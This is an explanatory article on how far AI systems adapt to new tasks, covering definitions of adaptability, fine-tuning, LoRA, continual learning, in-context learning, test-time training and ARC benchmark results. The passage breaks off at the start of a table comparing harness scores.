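# How far AI systems adapt to new tasks, and what adaptability implies for risk

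## What it means for an AI system to adapt

In artificial intelligence (AI), adaptability is a system's capacity to become competent at tasks that are new to it. It covers how quickly the system becomes competent, what resources it needs, and how wide a range of tasks it can learn. Researchers disagree about how adaptable present systems are and how to measure adaptability. Adaptability also matters to debates about safety, because a system that can take on tasks its designers never planned for may be harder to predict.

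A chess program can play better than any human and still be unable to learn draughts. A person can learn draughts in an afternoon, though they will probably play it badly for some time. Skill is how well a system performs a given task now, however it came to do so. The program has more skill at chess, but the person is more adaptable. Legg and Hutter (2007) drew the same contrast in *Universal Intelligence*, using a smaller change of task. If someone altered the rules of chess, they wrote, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten him, would be useless until people had reworked it.

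In humans, skill at a task usually comes with a general ability to learn new ones, so the two are easy to confuse in machines. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned the game through general abilities that would also help with many other tasks. A chess program's developers may instead have worked out how to play and written the answer into the program, in which case the intelligence behind the moves is largely theirs. Chollet argues that developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A high score on one task is therefore not enough to predict how well the system would do on another.

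Adaptability also differs from generality and from skill. Generality is the breadth of tasks that a system can perform or learn to perform. A package of a thousand fixed programs, each for a different game, would be fairly general but unable to learn another game. A different system might adapt quickly over a very small range, picking up any new card game within minutes but unable to do anything else. Legg and Hutter describe an agent that is adaptable without being skilled. It keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. Deep Blue would easily beat this agent at chess, but the agent would find simple regularities in a great many environments where Deep Blue would find none, and Legg and Hutter rank it as more intelligent than Deep Blue.

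Autonomy is how far a system acts without human direction. A thermostat runs unattended all winter with trivial skill and no adaptability. A language model that answers one question at a time may be competent in dozens of fields but act only when a user prompts it. Developers can make that same model much more autonomous by changing only its harness, the software that controls what information it receives and retains and what actions it can take. Some classifications already separate these properties. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) discusses one of them, the "levels of AGI" proposed by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, alongside older debates about human intelligence. Morris and colleagues separated depth (performance on specific tasks) from breadth (generality across tasks), and graded autonomy on another scale, from a tool under full human control to an agent that acts alone.

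### Tasks, training and what counts as new

A task is a kind of situation together with a standard of success, such as a chess position and the aim of winning, or a French sentence and the aim of translating it accurately into English. Most current AI systems handle tasks with a neural network, a large arrangement of simple calculations whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training. They run the network on examples or let it attempt tasks, and an algorithm scores the output and shifts the weights slightly in a direction that should improve the score. After many repetitions, the network performs well on material similar to its training material, and often on material that is somewhat different.

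It is hard to say how different a situation must be to count as new, because "new" has two meanings. Chollet distinguishes situations that the system has not met before from situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. Suppose an engineer trains a program to tell cats from dogs and tests it on photographs it has never processed. The photographs are new to the program, but the engineer knew that the test would involve cats and dogs and could shape the program accordingly. A stricter test would need something the engineer had not foreseen either.

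The distinction matters for testing. In the 1960s a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in human intelligence tests. Chollet observes that developers can study such puzzles in advance, work out the abstract form of the solution and code it in, in which case the developers, not the program, have passed the test. Giving a system many tasks does not remove the problem if its developers know all of them beforehand.

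Novelty is also a matter of degree. An unfamiliar photograph of a cat differs only slightly from the training data. A robot that has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen faces a wide variety of layouts and appliances, though they all belong to one recognisable kind of problem. The most novel tasks share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible continuation faces no novelty at all, so Chollet does not call its perfect play generalisation.

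### Narrow, general-purpose and superintelligent systems

Discussions of AI commonly sort systems into three categories. A narrow system is built and trained for a single task or a small family of tasks. Examples include Deep Blue and AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. A general-purpose system performs many distinct tasks without being rebuilt for each. The main examples are large language models, which produce text and computer code in response to written instructions. A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that would far exceed humans in nearly all cognitive tasks.

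A system that is superhuman at only one narrow task, such as chess, does not qualify for the last category. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that the best computers play chess far better than Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest human player, and that writing a program that can beat him is no longer particularly difficult.

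The three categories rank systems by breadth and level of performance, and don't directly include adaptability. Someone could in principle build a general-purpose system from fixed components, and a narrow system could keep learning within its own field. The classic description of superintelligence also concerns only performance. In 1966, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever, and Drexler (2019) notes in *Reframing Superintelligence* that the standard modern definition closely follows Good's. Neither definition specifies whether the machine would have to learn anything after it was built.

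### Doing and learning to do

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with something like human breadth, differ on this point. Goldfeder and colleagues sort them along two axes. The first is whether a system can do tasks from the outset or can learn to do them. The second is which tasks count: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

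Chollet's definition concerns learning, since it rests on how efficiently a system acquires skills, and its scope is human, since he takes human cognition as his frame of reference. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Goldfeder and colleagues read this as a definition about doing, with the widest possible scope, everything computable. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", which concerns doing and covers important human tasks, with importance judged by economic value. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which also concerns doing and covers the cognitive part of what humans can do.

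The map is useful, but its placement of Legg and Hutter is doubtful. They describe an intelligent agent as one that adapts and learns to deal with many different situations, and they treat speed of learning as close to the core of intelligence. Their formal measure scores performance, as the reward an agent earns across all environments. But the agent is not told which environment it is in, so it has to learn to score well across all of them, and in most cases it earns the reward by adapting.

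Hendrycks and colleagues base their definition on present performance but include a test of learning. They divide cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, one of which is the capacity to store new information from recent experience. They scored GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, at 27% overall and GPT-5, its 2025 successor, at 57%, but gave both zero for storage. Because the weights are equal, a system that retained nothing new but was otherwise perfect would score 90%, while someone who regarded learning as the core of intelligence might give it a very low score.

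The definitions also differ on whether AGI requires autonomy. OpenAI's includes it, but the one from Hendrycks and colleagues does not. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) attributes this omission to the structure of the human tests that Hendrycks and colleagues drew on. A system that matched an educated adult on every test, but acted only when prompted, could therefore satisfy their definition and fail OpenAI's. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), OpenAI's Charter dates from 2018, and a newer set of the company's principles gives AGI less prominence.

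Goldfeder and colleagues favour a definition based on learning, partly because, they argue, speed of adaptation can be measured, whereas a definition based on performance needs a list of tasks that never stops growing. In *ARC-AGI Series*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the current versions of Chollet's test, similarly accepts the automation of valuable work as a useful goal but rejects it as a measure of intelligence. The practical advantage of measuring speed is smaller than it seems, because speed has to be measured on some set of tasks, and somebody has to choose the set. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict theirs to tasks that have utility, but do not define utility.

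### Learning and competence

Drexler, an engineer then writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered the same distinction from the perspective of safety. He observed that people call a child intelligent because of what the child can learn, and an expert intelligent because of what the expert can do. Even a person could perform well without being able to learn, though the two abilities are so closely linked in humans that the two senses of "intelligent" seem to be one. If a drug stopped a brilliant scientist from forming long-term memories, the scientist could still produce brilliant solutions, and people would still call the scientist intelligent.

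AI engineers routinely separate competence from learning. Each released version of a system can be fixed software that does its work competently but no longer learns from it. In reinforcement learning, for example, rewards for good results shape a system's behaviour during training, and the trained system performs without them. The reverse is just as common, since a network at the start of training is not yet competent at anything but can become competent at a great deal with a good learning algorithm.

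Drexler also points out that a person learns from one life, in sequence, and passes knowledge on by teaching. Developers, by contrast, can pool the experience of very many running systems, train a new version on all of it, and distribute the result as a download. An observer who saw only the version in use might conclude that it was adapting, even though each copy was static and the learning happened when developers trained new versions.

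Drexler concluded that, because competence does not require continued learning, developers can in principle have a highly capable system that stays as it was when they tested it, avoiding the instability that continued learning could bring. This argument holds for changes to the weights but is less secure for behaviour, because a large language model with fixed weights can pick up a task from instructions or examples in its input, a process known as in-context learning. Such a model is static software in Drexler's sense, but it can still do things that nobody had asked of it before.

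### What a claim about adaptability has to specify

The statement that an AI system "can adapt" has no definite meaning until its author specifies the range of tasks, the resources the system can use and the help it gets from humans.

The range of tasks comes first because a system can be highly adaptable within one family of tasks and rigid outside it. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs can label new photographs but cannot fill in a tax return. Prior knowledge also matters. A person who learns draughts in an afternoon has less to learn because they already know about boards, turns and captures. As Chollet insists, a fair comparison of learners must account for what each knew at the start.

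Resources include time, data, computing power and the number of attempts. Legg and Hutter point out that a system with enough time might solve a hard problem with little intelligence, by trying vast numbers of possible solutions. Wang goes further, in a definition that *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes, and defines intelligence as adaptation by a system that has too little knowledge and too few resources. A public dispute over whether humans are general is largely about resources. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have maintained that the human brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that with finite time, memory and attention, people can manage only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. Both claims could be true, since they assume different amounts of resources.

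Claims about adaptation most often leave out how much humans helped. If IBM's engineers had rewritten Deep Blue to play draughts, it could have been said to "adapt", but the credit would have gone to the engineers. The same issue arises when people help less directly, by selecting the training examples, writing the instructions, building the harness or deciding when a new version is ready. Chollet notes that his two kinds of novelty become equivalent once the developer counts as part of the system. A company and its models together may therefore adapt quickly to almost anything customers want, even if none of those models could adapt to the same request on its own.

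## Adapting through further training

A developer can adapt an AI system to a new task by training it on that task, which changes its weights. How much training the system needs depends largely on its starting weights, which may be random or already useful from earlier training.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a system from the AI company DeepMind, started from random weights. It learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and beat a world-champion program at each. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) set out the method in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. A neural network takes in a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The program plays both sides of a game. Before each move it uses the network to run 800 simulations of how play might continue, and it favours the moves that the simulations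 explored most. A finished game scores 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the "loss", a number that measures how far off the network was:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

v is the network's estimate of the result and z is the actual result, so the first term shrinks as the estimates improve. The second term compares the network's move probabilities, p, with those from the simulations, π. The last term penalizes large weights, θ. The simulations usually find better moves than the network does alone, so the network can improve by imitating them, and a better network improves the next simulations.

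Training took about 9 hours for chess and 12 for shogi. The 2017 paper gave 34 hours for Go, but *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) updated this to 13 days. These times are short partly because DeepMind used so much hardware. In the 2017 work, 5,000 specialised chips generated the games, so nine hours of chess amounted to 45,000 chip-hours, or about five years on one chip. The chess network trained on 44 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years.

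Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, network design and settings for all three games, except that they scaled the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves. But they trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights, so skill at one game did not carry over to another. The chess network could not have processed a shogi position, because its input was an 8-by-8 board described in 119 layers, and shogi needed a 9-by-9 board in 362 layers.

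*Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first demonstration that a program can be both general and strong. This is a fair description of the algorithm, but each trained network was narrow. People also did part of the adapting by supplying each game's rules and deciding how to encode its board and moves. DeepMind's researchers suggested in 2018 that the method might extend to any game of perfect information, in which both players can see the whole position. There are many such games, but all of them have exact rules and a clear result.

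### Transfer from broad training

Developers first train large language models on a very large body of text, usually to predict the next word or fragment of a word. What a model learns in this stage, called pretraining, can make other tasks easier to learn later, an effect known as transfer.

Suppose a housing office wants to sort its letters into repairs, rent and complaints. A network with random weights would have to learn from the letters alone how words form sentences, and that "damp" and "leak" both suggest a repair. A pretrained model already has most of this in its weights, so it only has to learn the office's categories, which it can do from far fewer letters.

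Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), at OpenAI, measured the saving in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They trained pretrained models further on a new kind of data, then worked out how much of that data a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well from scratch. They called the difference the effective data transferred. If a pretrained model needed 1,000 examples to reach a level that a fresh model reached with 50,000, pretraining would have been worth 49,000 examples. When data for the new task was scarce, the amount transferred followed a power law, which can be written as:

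D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the amount of new data, N is the number of weights in the model, and k, α and β are constants fitted to the results. Hernandez and colleagues believe the exponents reflect how general the model is and how close the two kinds of data are. This closeness depends on direction, so moving from one kind of data to another may be easier than moving back. They also found that models trained from scratch on a fixed dataset eventually stopped improving as they grew, whereas pretrained models kept improving, though more slowly.

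More pretraining may not be able to replace data from the task itself. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fitted a formula of the following form to results from a model with 2.8 billion weights:

L = (P + G) × f^(−β) + E

L is the loss on the new task, f is the amount of data from that task, and E is a floor that training cannot get below. P shrinks towards zero as pretraining grows, but G, the "transfer gap", does not. A heavily pretrained model therefore needs little new data if G is small, but if G is large, the developer has to collect more examples of the task regardless of the amount of pretraining.

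*Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that, across several image tasks, the amount of pretraining data affected performance most, followed by model size, while the amount of task data had a fairly modest effect. This ranking is expected when the transfer gap is small, but it may not hold for a task that has little in common with the pretraining data.

### Fine-tuning

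Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on new data. The housing office would first collect letters that its staff had already sorted, and would set some aside for testing. It would then load a copy of the pretrained model and run it on a small batch of the remaining letters.

For each letter, the model assigns a probability to each possible label. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. If the correct label is "repairs" and the model gave it a probability of 0.1, the loss is −ln(0.1), or about 2.30. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11.

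An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. In the simplest version, every weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The developer chooses the learning rate, which is a small number. If it is too large, the updates can wreck what the model learned in pretraining, and if it is too small, the model barely changes. The process repeats with further batches, often going through the whole set several times. The developer periodically tests the model on the letters set aside. If accuracy on those starts to fall while accuracy on the training letters still rises, the model is probably memorising individual letters, and training should stop.

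### Low-rank adaptation

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory and storage. A popular training algorithm keeps two running averages in memory for every weight it trains, and the developer ends up with another full-sized model for each task. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, each task adds another 175 billion numbers to store.

*LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs far fewer computing resources. It leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The weights in one layer form a grid of numbers, or matrix, W, which converts a list of inputs, x, into a list of outputs, Wx. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B and A are much thinner matrices, and trains only B and A.

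Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, for a total of 16,777,216 weights. At a rank of 8, A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so it reduces the 4,096 inputs to eight numbers. B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and it expands those eight numbers into a change to each of the 4,096 outputs. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general number of trainable weights as the rank multiplied by the combined number of inputs and outputs. Here that is 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or about 0.4% of the number of weights in W.

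LoRA cannot make an arbitrary change to W, because the whole change to the layer has to pass through those eight numbers. *LoRA* nonetheless reports that the method performed as well as full fine-tuning or better on the models tested, including GPT-3. This suggests that the tasks tested needed only a fairly simple adjustment to what the models had already learned. For GPT-3, the method could reduce the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000 but the memory requirement by only a factor of three, presumably because the original weights still have to be in memory during training.

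*A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) describes the added matrices as pluggable. A developer can keep one base model with a separate adapter for each task, and can swap or combine adapters. Removing an adapter that turns out badly restores the original model. AlphaZero, by contrast, required a complete new network for each new game.

### Forgetting and interference

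If the housing office later fine-tunes its letter-sorting model on planning applications, the new loss will measure only mistakes on planning applications, so it won't penalise the model for getting worse at sorting letters. Both tasks depend on the same weights, so the updates can overwrite what the model needed to sort letters, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a natural consequence of compression, because a network with limited capacity has to lose some information to make room for more.

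Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data, or by penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. They can also train a separate LoRA adapter for each task, which leaves the base model intact. But a person or program then has to choose the right adapter each time, and training one adapter doesn't improve the model's performance with another. Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in harmful ways, which a later section covers.

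Training on several tasks at once doesn't always solve the problem. If one task needs a higher value of some weight and another needs a lower one, training may settle on a compromise that suits neither. Researchers call it negative transfer when learning one task makes a system worse at another. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute it to tasks that compete for capacity or pull the weights in conflicting directions, and they use it to argue for specialised systems. They doubt that one AI could match two specialists at folding proteins and folding laundry unless it developed separate internal parts for the two jobs. They note that some large models already send each input to only a subset of their weights, which they take as a sign that uniform sharing has limits.

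Goldfeder and colleagues support this with theory and examples but do not measure negative transfer. The work on pretraining shows that broad training can make a new task much easier. Both positions can be right, because whether training on one task helps or hurts another depends on how much structure the tasks share and how much spare capacity the model has. The housing office's two tasks share a lot, since both require the model to understand English, whereas tasks involving proteins and laundry probably share very little.

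Further training also needs data and some way to score the results. AlphaZero had both, because it could always play another game and the rules determined who had won. The housing office has to rely on letters that staff have sorted by hand. Some tasks, such as advising on a merger, may have few past examples and no agreed standard of success, or the result may take years to become clear. A developer can still fine-tune a model on whatever data exists, but can be much less sure that a lower loss means better advice.

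### Continual learning

Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge and skills without losing old ones. One approach is to have the model write its own training material. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT tried this in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) with a system called SEAL. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a "self-edit". A LoRA update then trains the model on that list, and the model answers questions about the passage without access to it.

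An outer loop trained the model to write better self-edits. In each round, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and the researchers trained it further on the ones that led to the largest improvements. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model with about 7 billion weights. Before any update, it answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning it on the passage itself raised this only to 33.5%, and fine-tuning it on implications it wrote without outer-loop training raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of the outer loop, it reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it achieved with material written by GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model.

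Zweiger and colleagues also tested for forgetting by giving the model a series of new passages, updating its weights after each one, and retesting it on the earlier ones. Its accuracy on earlier passages declined gradually but did not collapse. They had included nothing to protect old knowledge, so the result is closer to a baseline than to a limit on what the approach can do.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on 200 passages in a single run and asked it all 974 corresponding questions. SEAL's accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 47.0% for one passage at a time, and the researchers thought the updates were probably interfering with one another. When GPT-4.1 wrote the training material, the drop was larger, from 46.3% to 39.4%. But when the model trained on implications it had written before the outer loop, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 41.0%, so interference can't be the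 only factor. The single run also used five self-edits per passage, which makes the comparison less direct.

SEAL did well in a very small test on a second kind of task. The researchers used Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about 1 billion weights, and puzzles from ARC, Chollet's test of abstract reasoning. For each puzzle, the model chose how to vary the examples and which training settings to use for a temporary update, a form of test-time training. SEAL's choices led to a correct answer in 72.5% of attempts (29 of 40, with five attempts at each of eight puzzles), compared with 20% without the outer loop and 0% when the model only saw the examples in its input. The researchers had picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings, and the best settings designed by humans succeeded every time.

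The method also depends on a score, which SEAL got from questions and correct answers supplied with every passage. It could not have trained this way on ordinary documents, which lack them. Each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds to test, so testing a round of 250 one after another would take two to three hours. People also decided what a self-edit could contain. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), which continues this line of work with Qwen3-8B, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that collected new data or rewrote the software around the model. But both projects limited self-edits to training data and training settings, and applied them through a fixed update procedure.

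Behrouz and colleagues tried to reduce forgetting by changing the network itself. They compared current language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who, like the scientist in Drexler's example, cannot form lasting new memories. In a standard language model, some parts respond to every new word in the input, while the weights that hold long-term knowledge never change during use. Their design, called Hope, adds parts that update at speeds in between. The faster parts soon lose what they learn, while the slower ones retain it for longer. Information that has faded from one part can sometimes be recovered from another.

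To test this, they converted two Llama 3 models, with about 3 billion and 8 billion weights, and gave them extra training on 15 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The models then had to learn new categories over time, such as 77 types of customer query at a bank. Hope was more accurate than the same models without the new parts and than two established methods for continual learning. In another experiment, models learned to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, into English. A standard model performed adequately when it learned only one of the languages, but its performance dropped sharply when it learned one after the other. The version of Hope with the most added levels learned both in sequence and almost matched the standard model's single-language performance.

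The researchers also trained Hope from scratch, at sizes of up to 1.3 billion weights. At that size, it averaged 58.04 on a set of language and common-sense tests, against 53.38 for a standard design. The standard design was still better at retrieving details from its input, scoring 71.4 to Hope's 65.9 on one such test. These models are much smaller than GPT-3 and its successors, so how well the approach would work at the scale of leading systems is uncertain. Behrouz and colleagues write that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general.

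They also wrote that, as of December 2025, large language models were largely static after deployment and could not acquire lasting new abilities from use. This is a general description, not a survey of products, but it implies that widely used models did not update their own weights from their conversations.

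## Adapting during use

A language model with fixed weights can take on a task its developers never trained it for. It can use examples in its input, work through the problem in writing before answering, or rely on software that stores information between steps. Some developers let the weights change for a few seconds while the model works on a single problem.

### Learning from examples in the input

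Suppose a user types four lines and asks a model to complete the last one:

```
lamp, river, stone → stone, lamp
cloud, fork, green → green, cloud
seven, boat, wool → wool, seven
paper, night, spoon →
```

A capable model will answer "spoon, paper". The invented rule is to give the last word, then the first, and leave out the middle one. The user never stated this rule, and the model's weights do not change when it answers. If the user opened a new conversation and typed only the last line, the model could not infer the rule.

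This is called in-context learning. The context is all the text the model can use at once. The network calculates each new word from the whole context, so the examples affect the answer. It is less obvious why the calculation should follow the rule, since pretraining mainly rewarded the model for predicting the next word of ordinary text.

One explanation is that networks learn to copy patterns. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described a component they called an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of whatever came next. In small models, in-context learning improved sharply when these components formed during training, and it got worse when the researchers disabled them. This is good evidence for small models and simple patterns. But literal copying cannot produce "spoon, paper", because that sequence appears nowhere in the prompt.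 To produce it, the model has to match words by their position in the line.

Another explanation is that the examples tell the model which familiar task it is facing. To predict ordinary text, a model has to work out whether it is in the middle of a quiz, a translation or a shopping list. Researchers at Stanford proposed in 2021 that in-context learning is the same kind of inference, which follows Bayes' rule:

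P(task | examples) ∝ P(examples | task) × P(task)

Suppose the model initially gives "last word, then first" a 1% chance of being the task and another task 99%. If each example has a probability of 0.9 under "last word, then first" and 0.1 under the other task, one example raises the 1% to about 8%, and three raise it to about 88%. In support of this view, researchers at the University of Washington and Meta found in 2022 that models often did almost as well when the examples carried random labels instead of correct ones, so the examples must have conveyed the task's subject and format more than its rule. However, Google researchers found in 2023 that large models could follow examples with deliberately swapped labels, such as "negative" for favourable reviews, while small models mostly ignored the swap. Large models can therefore learn at least some rules from the prompt that contradict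 their training.

Training may also build a learning procedure into the weights. In 2022, Stanford researchers trained networks on lists of inputs and outputs, each list generated by a different linear function. Given examples from a new function, the networks predicted further outputs about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method. That setting was artificial, and a large language model may well use all of these mechanisms at once.

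### The Adaptive Agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes the Adaptive Agent, or AdA, an earlier system that DeepMind trained specifically to learn a new task within minutes. AdA moves around a simulated three-dimensional world and receives a goal, such as getting one object next to another. Each task has its own rules about what happens when objects meet. If a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, for example, both might vanish and a purple cube might appear. The researchers could hide some or all of the rules, and AdA then had to discover them by experiment.

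AdA gets several attempts at each task, each lasting between 10 and 40 seconds. The world returns to its starting state after every attempt, but AdA keeps its memory of earlier attempts. During training, it had up to six attempts at a task, and reinforcement learning adjusted its weights to increase the reward. An agent that used its early attempts to find the rules and its later ones to exploit them would get more reward, so training favoured weights that produced this behaviour. After training, the weights stayed fixed, and AdA held anything it learned about a new task in its memory.

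AdA's score improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks. On 30 tasks designed by hand, its scores rose about as steeply from one attempt to the next as those of human players. The comparison of absolute scores is less reliable, because the players reported lag that may have held them back. In one task that required combining the right objects, AdA tried different combinations at first, then repeated the successful one more efficiently. After eight attempts, it performed nearly as well as a version fine-tuned for such tasks.

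This speed depended on a very large amount of training. The version that played alone trained for 100 billion steps, which is more than a century of play at normal speed, and *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) gives the length of one training run as five weeks. The tasks came from a pool of 25 billion, and software selected those on which AdA seemed to have the most room to improve. Models of the same size that trained with a pool of 200 million scored lower on new tasks. AdA also failed at a task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in its training world.

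*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of research on training systems to learn, still describes AdA as the state of the art in its branch of the field.

### Reasoning before answering

A model that answers immediately has to use its first guess about the rule. Developers can instead train it to write out intermediate steps before answering, usually by rewarding it for correct final answers to problems that a computer can check. These are called reasoning models.

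The difference matters for puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1, the first version of Chollet's test. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid. Suppose a shape moves to the right in every pair. A reasoning model might write that shapes move two cells, and find that this fits the first pair. In the second pair the shape moved three cells, so the model drops that rule. It then notices that the shapes stopped at a grey line, checks this against all the pairs, and uses it for the answer. A model that answers immediately cannot test its ideas against the examples in this way.

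Larger pretrained models had made little progress on these puzzles. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), wrote that scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 75.7% within a computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that the earlier models failed because models without reasoning can only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data, whereas each puzzle needs a new rule.

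That explanation fits the results, but OpenAI had also trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, so part of its lead over GPT-4o may have come from familiarity with the format. The gain from 75.7% to 87.5% is clearer evidence because it came from more computation during use, although it took 172 times as much.

Developers can also use software outside the model to manage the checking. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC tests, describes "refinement loops", in which software has a model generate an answer, verifies it, and asks for a correction. Either way, the check depends on the examples available. A wrong rule can fit three example pairs perfectly, and many practical tasks have no examples to check against.

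### Test-time training

Test-time training uses the examples in the input for the fine-tuning described in the previous section. The model trains on the few examples that come with one puzzle, answers that puzzle, and then returns to its original weights.

Three examples are too few to train on directly, so the software first makes variants. It can rotate or mirror all the grids in a puzzle, swap the colours, or change the order of the examples. Rotations and reflections alone give eight versions of each grid, so three examples become 24. The software has to apply the same change to every grid in the puzzle. If shapes fall to the bottom in the original puzzle, they rise to the top in the upside-down version, and the model has to work out the direction from the other examples. The software can also hide the answer to one example and train the model to predict it from the rest.

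*Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) describes how one team, the ARChitects, did this step. They trained a small LoRA adapter for 64 passes over a single puzzle's examples, which took 12 or 51 seconds on one consumer graphics card, depending on the model. They started every puzzle from the same base model, so nothing carried over between puzzles.

Variants also help to choose the answer. The model can assign a probability to a proposed answer in each of several orientations, and the software multiplies these probabilities. An answer that gets 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 has a product of 0.10, while one that gets 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 has a product of only about 0.04. The software therefore chooses the first answer, which has a moderate probability in every orientation.

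*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers' report on that year's competition, traces test-time training to Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, whom the organisers first saw using it in 2023. In the 2024 competition, the method reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, scored about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations.

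The 2025 competition used ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about ten times as long. NVARC, a team from the chip company NVIDIA, won with 24% on the private puzzles, using a model with 4 billion weights. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that NVARC's entry built on the ARChitects' method and cost $0.20 per puzzle, and that the second and third teams scored 16.53% and 12.64%. By July 2026, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, though such models are far larger than the ones that competed.

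It is hard to say how much of this success came from adapting during use, because NVARC had also trained its model beforehand on many artificial puzzles. The survey of ARC research puts the number at 103,000 in one passage and 266,000 in another. Later work on the same model, in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), added more training on real ARC puzzles before any puzzle-specific updates and averaged 31.72% over 22 runs. That average comes from a different hidden set, so it can't be compared directly with NVARC's 24%. But both projects trained the model extensively on this kind of puzzle before the test, which left the temporary update fairly little to change. The update can still be decisive, as it was in Zweiger and colleagues' small experiment with ARC puzzles.

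### Memory across many steps

A model's context has a maximum size. A puzzle with a single answer fits easily, but a long game or a programming project may not. When a task doesn't fit, the model needs a way to carry what it has found from one step to the next.

The simplest way for a model to adapt during use is to write short notes, which the harness includes in later inputs. When ARC Prize had GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, play unfamiliar games, one of its notes read "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that "P" gave the player's position and "empty" meant the player was carrying nothing.

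A harness can also keep the model's full reasoning from earlier steps (retained reasoning). This preserves ideas that the model did not write down in its notes, but it fills the context faster. When the context is nearly full, the harness can delete the oldest material or replace it with a summary (compaction).

These choices can greatly affect scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a July experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's leading model. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games without instructions and scores players on how few actions they need compared with people. OpenAI was puzzled that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple games, and its researchers examined some of the attempts.

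They found two problems in the official harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, and had to work out the game again before every move. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest messages, so the model could no longer see its early moves.

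OpenAI reran the games with retained reasoning and compaction, two settings it already used in its own products. The model spent less time on each action, and its strategies became more coherent. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first. It produced about one-sixth as much text overall.

The title's claim that scores tripled is correct for one pair of figures, but another score for the same model was also in circulation:

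| Score | Games | Harness |
|---|---|---|
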